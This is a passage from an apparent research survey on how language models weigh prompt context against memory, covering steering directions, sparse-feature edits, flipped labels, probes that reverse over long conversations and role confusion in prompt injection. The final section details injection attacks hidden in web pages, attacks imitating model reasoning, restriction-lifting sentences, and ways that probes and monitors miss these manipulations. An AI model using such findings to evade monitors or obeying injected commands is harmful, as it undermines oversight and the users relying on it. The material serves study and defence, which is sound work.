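With c = 6, the model should answer London, and with c = −6, it should answer Paris. Pair accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 95 percent for the same model with written instructions. Setting a single number in one layer can thus replace the written instruction with a loss of 12 points. The loss may mean that the instruction also acts through other directions or layers, or that one fixed value of c doesn't suit every question.

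### Other versions and other models

The direction learned in the fine-tuned model also worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning, where it gave a pair accuracy of 73 percent with no examples in the prompt, well above what written instructions achieved in that model. With ten examples in the prompt, it did even better in the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, than in the fine-tuned model. It was much less effective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because that version's weights differed most from those of the first fine-tuned model.

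Among differently prepared versions of Llama, those in which the two instructions pushed the hidden state further apart along u had higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. The same procedure found directions that worked about as well in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B v0.3, where the correlation exceeded 0.87.

The code repository, *context vs prior finetuning*, lists layer 27 of 42 for Gemma and layer 16 of 32 for Mistral. The relative depth is 0.64 in Gemma and 0.50 in both Mistral and Llama. The recommended values also differ widely, from ±5 in Mistral to −100 and 150 in Gemma, so a value that suits one model would not work in another.

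### Is the direction fundamental?

Minder and colleagues call the subspace fundamental, meaning that the model can already choose a source and that different kinds of training or prompting only give it a way to set this value. The success in the untuned assistant supports this, because it shows that fine-tuning on the task did not create the direction from scratch. However, all the Llama versions descend from the same base model and share most of their weights, so transfer between them is weaker evidence than finding the direction independently in each one would be.

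Steering the base model without examples produced a pair accuracy of 0. The direction may still be present, since the base model has not learned to follow instructions or answer in one word, and ten examples were enough to make the same direction effective. But the result does show that the direction only selects between abilities that the prompt or earlier training has already made available.

Steering also works best when the model can copy its answer from the context. In the arithmetic task, for example, the models follow the context better when it contains the full answer, (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it contains only 5 + 1 = 8 and they still have to divide by 2. The direction may therefore control copying from the prompt more than reasoning from it, and an injected instruction usually calls for an action rather than a word to copy.

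The training procedure also searches for a direction that flips the answer, so it may find one that the model does not normally use. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) discuss this problem for the same family of methods in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They guard against it by comparing the learned subspace with random ones and testing it on tasks it was not trained on. By this standard, the transfer to untuned models and the correlation with pair accuracy are better evidence for the Llama direction than the 83 percent.

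Their own study concerns a related choice. The model reads that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and has to report one of the colours. A learned subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour it named. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a character's belief, also controlled others, such as the past or a hypothetical situation. This shows that a small subspace can select between sources in other tasks too, though it doesn't replicate the choice between prompt and memory, because both colours come from the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intervention worked best at layer 34 of 36, far later than Llama's layer 16.

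### Steering with sparse features

Evidence that depends on neither written instructions nor fine-tuning comes from SpARE, the method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any time:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b

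Each fᵢ is a fixed direction, each zᵢ measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant offset. These experiments used 131,072 features per layer.

SpARE first gives the model passages that contradict its memory and sorts the runs by the source the model chose of its own accord. It keeps the few features whose activity best predicts this choice and assigns each to the source for which it is more active on average. To steer a new prompt towards memory, it removes the active context features and tops up the memory features:

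h′ = h + α · (added memory features − removed context features)

The removal never exceeds a feature's current activity, and the addition stops at the feature's average level in runs that used memory.

The table below shows the effects of the edits on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with altered passages. Its last two columns give the percentage of answers that matched the desired source before and after steering towards it.

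| Model | Edited layers | Relative depth | Towards memory | Towards prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13–16 | 0.41–0.50 | 27 → 48 | 43 → 78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12–15 | 0.38–0.47 | 22 → 44 | 42 → 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23–25 and 29–31 | 0.55–0.60 and 0.69–0.74 | 26 → 44 | 46 → 74 |

These layers fit well with those Minder and colleagues found with a different method. The Llama-3 edits cover four of the five layers whose attention outputs switch the choice, and Gemma's layer 27 lies between the two edited ranges. Editing one layer at a time in Llama-3 and Gemma again worked best in the middle layers, where a probe also detected the conflict most accurately. But SpARE is far from a reliable switch, since fewer than half of the answers matched memory even after steering towards it.

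Both parts of the edit were necessary. Removing the unwanted source's features without adding the wanted ones left the model with no correct answers of either kind, and adding the wanted features without removing the others gave worse results than not editing the model. Editing towards memory at layer 15 also made the conflict probe immediately less accurate, as if the passage no longer contradicted what the model knew. A monitor for conflicts at that depth could therefore miss a contradiction that is still in the prompt.

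*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) also controls the outcome, without locating a switch in the model, by using small additional models and an adjustable strength. At a strength of −2, a score for reliance on the context fell by 15.9 points in a Llama model and 32.8 in a Qwen model.

### Entropy neurons in the last layer

Some candidates for a control act much later in the network. Entropy neurons are units in the feed-forward blocks that change how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, with little effect on how it ranks the possible next words. They write to the hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks the parts that do affect the word scores.

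Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons hold back copying from the prompt. They used repetitive prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and selected entropy neurons in the last layer of five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They selected no more than 2 in 1,000 of that layer's feed-forward neurons in any model, and only 12 neurons in Phi-1.5. They then fixed each selected neuron at its average activity and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of the same size.

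The source of the answer changed in only 0.1 to 1 percent of cases. In each model, this was still more than for at least 91 percent of the random sets, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons play a significant role in choosing the source. The small effect is unsurprising because the models always output their most likely word, and neurons that mostly affect how evenly probability is spread across words will rarely change which word is most likely.

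The direction of the changes also gives little evidence of a switch between memory and prompt. In Llama-3-8B, fixing the neurons changed 0.5 percent of remembered answers to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.9 percent for random neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, it changed none. Only in Phi-1.5 (0.4 percent) and Mistral-7B (2.2 percent) did it cause more of these changes than fixing random neurons.

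The larger shifts towards the prompt came from answers that had matched neither the prompt nor memory. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent of these answers shifted, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. Some of these answers do come from memory. When told that Craiova is on the continent of India, Pythia continued with "Romania", which counted as neither because the recorded answer was "Europe". The neurons may therefore slightly reduce copying from the prompt, but nothing suggests that they control which source the model uses.

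### A part of the hidden state that the output barely uses

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found a much larger effect in similar directions before the last layer. They use "dark space" to mean the 5 percent of directions to which the unembedding matrix responds least (205 directions each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B). The logit lens barely detects this part of the hidden state. In layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the dark-space part between token positions and kept the rest of each hidden state in place, except for adjusting its overall length.

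In Qwen3-8B, the share of NQ-Swap questions for which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88 to 22 percent. Shuffling other directions that harmed ordinary text prediction equally lowered it only to 81 percent. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by no more than 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more weakly, with a drop from 83 to 65 percent on NQ-Swap and from 96 to 92 percent on a second set of conflicts.

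Across the layers tested, the remembered answer became more likely by almost the same amount as an unrelated wrong answer, so it gained no special advantage even though the result looks like a switch to memory. The same kind of disruption also stopped Qwen3-8B from repeating sequences of random tokens, for which it has no remembered answer. The dark space therefore seems to help the model read from the prompt, and damaging it weakens the prompt's influence without specifically favouring memory.

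### One number or two?

A single direction can represent a choice between Paris and London, because more of one means less of the other. Many prompts don't pose such a choice, because the context may agree with the model's memory, or each may supply half of the information needed for the answer. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested the method of Minder and colleagues on these cases in the same three model families.

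Along the single direction, the values for agreement, conflict and the other cases overlapped and centred near zero, so Islam and colleagues trained two perpendicular directions, one for memory and one for the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers that mattered were again in the middle. Patching from a prompt that allowed both sources into one that allowed only memory had the strongest effect at layers 13 to 18. When the second prompt allowed only the context, the effect was strongest at layers 15 to 17. Across three models and four datasets, setting the two values by hand produced the same answers as written instructions in 83 to 96 percent of cases.

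Steering with the two directions also reduced unsupported claims in longer answers. A larger model judged that 243 of 450 Llama responses contained unsupported claims without steering, and 193 did with steering. An earlier method that did not use these directions reduced such claims more, so the balance between memory and prompt explains only some of these errors.

These results narrow the claim of a switch but don't refute it, because Minder and colleagues studied only conflicts between memory and prompt. They also make the single direction harder to use in a monitor, because a value near zero could mean that the two sources agree, that the model is combining them, or that it has not settled on either.

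## Where do examples, redefinitions and long conversations change a learned meaning?

The conflicts so far concerned single facts, such as the capital of France. A prompt can also change how the model uses a word or a whole category. If every example in the prompt labels a positive review "negative", the default reading keeps the ordinary meanings of the two labels, and the override swaps them. Learning such a pattern from examples, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Researchers have measured the change layer by layer for flipped labels. The evidence for words that an instruction redefines is mostly about behaviour. In long conversations, even the directions that probes rely on can reverse.

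### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether OpenAI and Google models follow examples with flipped labels. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels and scored the models' answers against the original, correct labels. Guessing gives 50 percent on a two-way task, so only a score well below 50 shows an override. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it followed the examples more than three quarters of the time. The GPT-3 models fell only to guessing level. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31 percent, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing.

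### Critical layers

Halawi and colleagues looked for the layers where this happens. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. In the false prompts, they consistently gave each class the label of another class. They then used the logit lens to measure the accuracy of the model's prediction after every layer.

In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate after correct and false examples. Accuracy then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, after which it kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. They formally defined the point of divergence as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size.

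| Model | Number of layers | Critical layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B-Instruct | 44 | 10–13 | 0.23–0.30 |

Each model's critical layers were nearly the same for almost all datasets, but they vary widely between models. A monitor placed according to the GPT-J result would be at far too late a layer in Pythia to detect the start of the split.

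With false examples, Llama-2-7B was more accurate on all 14 datasets when stopped after 19 layers than when run in full, as expected if the late layers cause the errors. Zeroing the late layers raised average accuracy by about 10 points in GPT-J, but only by about 3 in GPT-2 XL and 1 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each accuracy. With correct examples, zeroing them lowered GPT-J's accuracy by less than 2 points.

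The early predictions seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a set of film reviews, stopping early no longer beat guessing. So at layer 13 the model has the default reading of the labels, not a judgment about the review that it could express in any labels. The examples then override that default reading.

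### Heads that copy false labels

Ablating late attention heads helped GPT-J almost as much as removing whole layers, so Halawi and colleagues searched these heads for a cause. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A false induction head would find an earlier example of the same class as the new input and copy its wrong label. Their score for such behaviour is

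PM = A_same − A_other / (number of labels − 1)

where A_same is the head's attention to the labels of same-class examples, and A_other its attention to all other labels. The scores stayed low in early layers and rose around the critical ones.

Halawi and colleagues then removed the five highest-scoring heads of GPT-J, about 1 percent of its heads. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9 percent on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. They had chosen the heads using a toy dataset of objects labelled as plants, sports or animals, so the heads' behaviour carries over to other tasks. But when only half of the labels were false, the reduction averaged 15 percent.

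Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, shows that copying from a matching example can't be the whole explanation. All eight examples carried the label "cat", and the new input described a dog. Six open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12 percent of the time. Liu then replaced the label with a mixture of five nonsense words, so there was no single wrong label to copy. The four models tested this way still gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 percent and gave the nonsense words 42 to 67 percent. The examples therefore also narrow which words count as possible answers.

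Liu reports that Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, first computes the right answer and then overwrites it. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11 and in none by layer 14. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every scored input described a dog, so a general preference for the word "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same curves. With balanced examples, the lens also ranked "dog" higher almost always at layers 9 to 11, yet the full model was right only 49 percent of the time.

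The patching results don't have this problem. In Pythia-1B, also with 16 layers, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced examples. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the balanced run's 0.44, and layer 7 alone restored about half the difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best single layer restored only 7 percent, and it took five layers between 7 and 15 to restore 89 percent. The same override can thus depend on different numbers of layers in different small models.

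### Stopping early as a safeguard

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) turned the finding of Halawi and colleagues into a method for protecting models from corrupted contexts. After each layer in the second half of the model, the method reads off the most likely answer. If its probability exceeds a threshold λ, the model gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. If no answer exceeds the threshold, the method uses the model's answer to the question without the context, which is the default reading. The method never exits in the first half because early layers often assign high probability to wrong answers.

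To set λ, the researchers compare errors with and without the context on a set of calibration examples and require that

average(loss with context − loss without context) ≤ ε

where ε is the harm that the user is willing to accept. On eight classification tasks, two Llama models and two variants trained for early exits stayed within the limit.

The guarantee covers the average over inputs that resemble the calibration data. Wynn and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against particular worst-case prompts, which are the ones an attacker would look for. On some tasks, no threshold both blocked the false examples and kept the full benefit of correct ones. They also tested an older model, T5-Large, on questions about a passage. It fell back to answering without the passage for only 3.0 percent of misleading passages and 0.9 percent of helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage,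 the fallback answer was better 71 percent of the time.

### Do small models learn the flipped mapping?

Studies of small models seem to disagree about whether they can follow flipped labels at all. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews dropped from 90 to 47 percent, so it followed the flipped labels 53 percent of the time. The examples were enough to stop the model from reliably using the ordinary meaning, but it didn't reliably use the new one either. Eight examples are also few compared with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used for a two-way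 task.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models of about 1 billion parameters gain from consistently flipped examples. They tested three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers. All seven scored better with the examples, and the transformers gained most. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues counted the flipped label as correct. A model that sticks to the ordinary meaning therefore starts far below chance, and it can gain many points just by becoming undecided. Krishna Kumar's Llama model would gain 43 points by the same measure.

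Wang and colleagues also looked for the heads that carry a task from the examples to the answer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled examples, and checked whether the right answer became more likely. In both hybrids, the most effective heads were in the attention layers, not the state-space layers. The search used ordinary labels, so it doesn't show where a flip takes place.

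### Two contributions to one answer

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a more complete account of the mechanism. It mainly studies Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, using prompts with up to twelve labelled sentences. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads copy the category of each example sentence to the token of the label that follows it. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the category of the new sentence at the last token. About ninety "reader" heads, most of them in layers 21 to 29, then attend from the last token to the labels with a matching category and copy them. Heads and feed-forward blocks in the last layers turn the result into word scores.

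The model copies categories at the label tokens, so a logit lens on the last token can't detect the copying. The critical layers that Halawi and colleagues found may therefore mark where the examples begin to affect the answer, after the model has already processed them elsewhere. More heads are also involved than the five in GPT-J would suggest. Removing any single head changed the result by at most 0.14 nats (a difference of 1 nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability), while removing twenty reader heads together lowered it by 0.74 nats.

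To study flipped labels, Gao and Gao gave the model the same examples twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two exchanged. For each version they measured the margin m, the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other. They then split it into two parts:

R = (m_natural + m_flipped) / 2

P = (m_natural − m_flipped) / 2

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the ordinary meaning of the words. The margin for flipped labels is R − P, so the model follows the examples only if R is larger than P. Gao and Gao repeated the measurement in four sizes of Qwen3. They also removed heads one at a time from the upper half of each model to find "brakes", heads that reduce the influence of word meaning.

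| Qwen3 model | Number of layers | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Flipped-label margin | Brakes on word meaning | Their summed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 23 | 1.73 |
| 1.7B | 28 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 24 | 2.06 |
| 4B | 36 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 54 | 3.61 |
| 8B | 36 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74 | 4.03 |

This reproduces the size effect that Wei and colleagues observed and gives it a clearer interpretation. Larger models keep the ordinary meaning, since P also grows with size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The growth of the brakes may contribute, but four models from one family can't establish that, and a larger P also gives the brakes more to suppress. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4B model, both parts were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model and their ratio was nearly the same, so flipped labels still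 left the model close to undecided.

The two parts also seem to rely on different components. Removing most feed-forward blocks outside the last layers worsened performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. This suggests that these blocks supply much of the word meaning, while attention brings in the examples.

### Words redefined by an instruction

An instruction can change a word's meaning without any examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. For example, a model told to read "letter" as "mouse" should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Averaged over all pairs, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0 to 59 percent, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18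 to 2 percent.

Goworek and Dubossarsky found that one more sentence, placed without explanation between the instruction and the completion, could undo the redefinition. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word in its new sense, left the redefinition intact, but "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the preferred completion again. An ordinary sentence about a letter only weakened the effect. When the instruction ran the other way, from "mouse" to "letter", "The letter eats crumbs" reversed it. Without a redefinition, the same sentences had almost no effect. None of them contains an instruction, so a detector trained to recognise instructions would be unlikely to flag the one that cancels the redefinition.

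The study measures behaviour in a single model and offers no evidence about layers. It also doesn't show whether the model interprets the word differently or only produces it differently. The pattern held for four other wordings on a subset of 56 pairs. One of these wordings told the model to change how it reads the word but not how it uses it. The completions changed anyway, so they probably don't measure interpretation alone.

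### Old and new meanings in the hidden states

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, also traced new meanings through the layers, but used examples instead of an instruction. They arranged familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid or a ring. The prompt for the grid was a long list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before it, and the prompt for the ring was a series of neighbouring pairs. The model had to continue with a valid neighbour, which it could work out only from the prompt.

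In Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, the researchers averaged the hidden states of each word over its recent occurrences and plotted how the words lay relative to one another. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. Around layer 26, they were on opposite sides, where the ring had placed them. Park and colleagues measured the fit to the new arrangement by

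E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h is the averaged hidden state. E is small when neighbours have similar hidden states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's answers began to improve quickly, as the list grew longer.

A model can follow a new meaning while still representing the old one. When the ring consisted of the days of the week in a scrambled order, the model followed that order if the list was long enough. But at layer 21, the two directions that separated the words most still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth directions. A monitor that tracked only the first two directions would have missed this override.

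It is less clear how much the model relies on the new arrangement. Neighbours on the grid also stand next to each other in the prompt, so attention that simply mixes nearby words would also pull their hidden states together. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues found that changing the hidden states along the plotted directions affected the model's choice of valid neighbours. But a follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), reports that models often can't flexibly use the arrangements they form this way.

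### When a probe's direction reverses

Longer conversations can change more than the meaning of single words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google with 62 layers. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the token "Yes" or "No". For a set of questions, they computed

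margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A positive margin means that the probe ranks true answers higher overall, and a negative one means that its ranking has reversed.

In a short game, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two sample questions received false answers. The probe then scored false answers to new science questions above true ones, reversing its usual order. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

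The first probe might have learned which answer is expected instead of which is true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second one on prompts with and without the game, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both. They then replayed two conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one in which the assistant promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe stayed roughly correct on general science questions throughout, but its output reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

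The model's answers changed along with the probe's scores. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about them fell from 78 percent to 0, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 95 percent. In a scripted argument about machine consciousness, the probe's scores moved back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A science fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in what it has learned. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change.

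Probing a different layer doesn't avoid the reversal. The probe became reliable at separating true from false answers only at about layers 24 to 26, a little over a third of the way through the model, and the reversal was already present there. It persisted through the later layers with some variation. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a layer where the model still represents the true answer as true before the conversation takes effect, at least along directions found in this way.

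Good results on short test prompts are weak evidence that a monitor fitted on short prompts will still work fifty messages into a conversation. Testing it on general questions during the conversation wouldn't expose the failure either, because its scores on those questions stayed roughly correct while its scores on the conversation's topic reversed. The evidence covers only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and the probe reads the hidden state after the answer has begun, so it doesn't show what caused the answer.

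A separate experiment steered the model earlier, at the token before the answer, along a direction associated with "yes". In an empty conversation, this made the model more likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the full conversation about chakras, it made the model more likely to say no. In the conversation about consciousness, steering still made yes more likely, so steering that works as intended in one long conversation may not do so in another.

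## Does the model keep track of who is speaking?

The same words can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote them. An assistant should usually upload a file if its user asks, but not if the request comes from a web page it is summarising. The model can make this distinction only if its hidden states contain some record of the source. The role tags, special markers around each message, supply this information, but a text's style and its place in the prompt also suggest who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which of these cues the hidden states follow.

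### Probes for roles

In ordinary conversations, user messages have user tags and also sound like questions or requests, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise either the tags or the style. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of neutral text, mostly 1,024 tokens long, and put each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could only learn how the tags changed the hidden states. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves and used filler text to keep position from revealing the role.

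Ye and colleagues trained one linear probe at each layer to give every token a probability for each role, with the probabilities adding up to 1. They call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness", and the other roles have corresponding scores.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on new neutral passages and also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, a probe on the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, passed this check. User messages had an average user score of 74 percent, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent, and its replies had an average reply score of 96 percent.

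Ye and colleagues then deleted all the tags, and none of these averages changed by more than about four points. The probes had learned only from tags, but they also responded to style. When the researchers put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning text still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text.

### User messages inside tool tags

An agent faces the opposite problem when a web page contains text that sounds like its user. To simulate this, Ye and colleagues put 200 conversations in tool tags and measured the scores of the user messages in four open models.

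| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score fell by 3 to 12 points in the third column, whereas it would have fallen to nearly 0 if the scores followed the tags. The wrong tag had no more effect on the models' own replies, which had reply scores of 85 to 98 percent inside tool tags.

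These figures come from the middle layers, but the pattern holds throughout the network. In the layer-by-layer traces, the scores with tool tags stay close to those with the correct tags. The scores without any tags often lie between the two, so the tags shift the hidden states in the right direction, but only weakly. Style affects the scores more than the tags do from the early layers onward, so moving a monitor that uses these probes to a deeper layer would not solve the problem.

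Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the hidden states). Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The probes could tell the tags apart on neutral text, so the hidden states do contain the tag when the wording doesn't suggest a role. The probes' role probabilities also have to add up to 1, so a strong response to user style lowers the tool score even if the tool tag is still readable along some other direction. A linear probe trained on neutral passages may not find that direction in conversations.

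Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *Readable Before Actionable* that models can represent a related distinction well, between a command to carry out and a command to process. They kept a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" fixed and varied the request around it, which told the model either to execute the command or to summarise it as a note. Only some versions had quotation marks, and the strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role that had held in training. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that saw only length, punctuation and similar features did no better than chance. The wording of the user's request, rather than the tags, determined the role in this experiment, so the result is compatible with the weak effect of tags.

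### Does the role score explain successful injections?

If the model treats text as a user's because it sounds like a user's, injections with a higher user score should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b as an agent that summarises web pages. Every page contained the same injected command, placed in one of 212 templates, some of which attributed the command to the user or to a tool. The researchers measured the user score on the command alone. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. For the paper's own attack, which imitates the model's reasoning, success also rose with the reasoning score.

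Templates that named the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user score. They might simply be more persuasive, so Ye and colleagues included the declared role in a regression:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 · (user score) + 0.84 · (declares user) − 0.64 · (declares tool)

The last two terms are 1 or 0, and the user score runs from 0 to 1. With the declared role held constant, a user score 0.1 higher multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The standard error of 1.30 gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The score therefore helps predict success even when the declared role is known.

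This is still a correlation, because the researchers varied the text, not the hidden state. A template could raise the user score and separately make the command more convincing. All the agent attacks used a single model, and the probing covered only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) has since adapted the probes to a Qwen model (at layer 20) and a Gemma model (at layer 16) to test them as injection detectors.

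A causal test would change the hidden state along a role direction without changing the text. Yu and colleagues did this with a direction they defined themselves, the average hidden state for commands to execute minus the average for commands to treat as data. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, they took 100 pairs of prompts, each with one weather request and one calculation request, and swapped only the two prompts' positions along this direction at the last token. Swapping at layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool, but swapping at layers 18 to 22 changed 82 to 98 percent of choices. Swapping everything except this direction changed only 4 to 7 percent.

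A probe could read the role before these late layers, so the result again shows that a probe can read the role at a layer where the model doesn't use it. The result is weaker evidence about authority, because both prompts in a pair were genuine user requests that differed in the tool they needed. If exchanging the "role" direction switches the tool, the direction must also carry information about the tool at those layers.

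The results with injected instructions are mixed. On a set of simple prompts, reducing the hidden state along the role direction at layer 24 lowered attack success from 46 to 26 percent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and encounter injections, the same direction separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.84 at layer 24. But editing along it barely changed the attack success rate on the benchmark's Slack tasks, which was originally 34.6 percent. Editing along a second direction, computed from hijacked and resisted runs, lowered the rate to 21.2 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the role direction lowered the rate only from 32.5 to 31.6 percent, while the second direction lowered it to 19.5 percent.

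On realistic tasks, this role direction predicted success without controlling it. That doesn't refute Ye and colleagues' account, since they trained their probes on tags and may have found a different direction. However, they report no comparable intervention. The rise from 2 to 70 percent is good evidence that the user score is informative, but much weaker evidence that it measures the cause.

### Position as a cue for system authority

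Position seems to be the main cue for the system role in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Whatever text came first had a system score near 100 percent, and the score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The real system prompt scored only about 5 percent, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, the score fell quickly from one token to the next.

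The probe could not have learned to link position with role from its training data, where position didn't reveal the role. The model probably did learn this link, because its system prompt normally comes first. Ye and colleagues tested position in only this model and note that system-prompt training differs a lot between models. The probe's scores have some bearing on which instruction the model obeys. The ratio of system to user score predicted whether a user's instruction would override a conflicting system prompt. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length.

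Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found the same cue in behaviour. They asked whether training against injections teaches a model to tell roles apart or only to recognise suspicious text. In their first test, a system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and an added sentence lifted the restriction. A model that respects roles should ignore this sentence in the user's message and follow it in the system prompt. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 percent when it was in the system prompt, so it was somewhat sensitive to the role. After fine-tuning on data for the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 percent of the time. The training did not improve the model's resistance to users, which was already complete, and it left the model almost insensitive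 to which role lifted the restriction.

To find out what a model learns instead, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system prompt named a task, such as translation, and the user's message could be read as either an instruction or text to work on. Resistance to one set of hijacking attempts rose from 4 to 33 percent. But when they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the model's output mostly stayed the same. It had learned which kinds of task to carry out, regardless of who requested them. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut and raised resistance to 72 percent.

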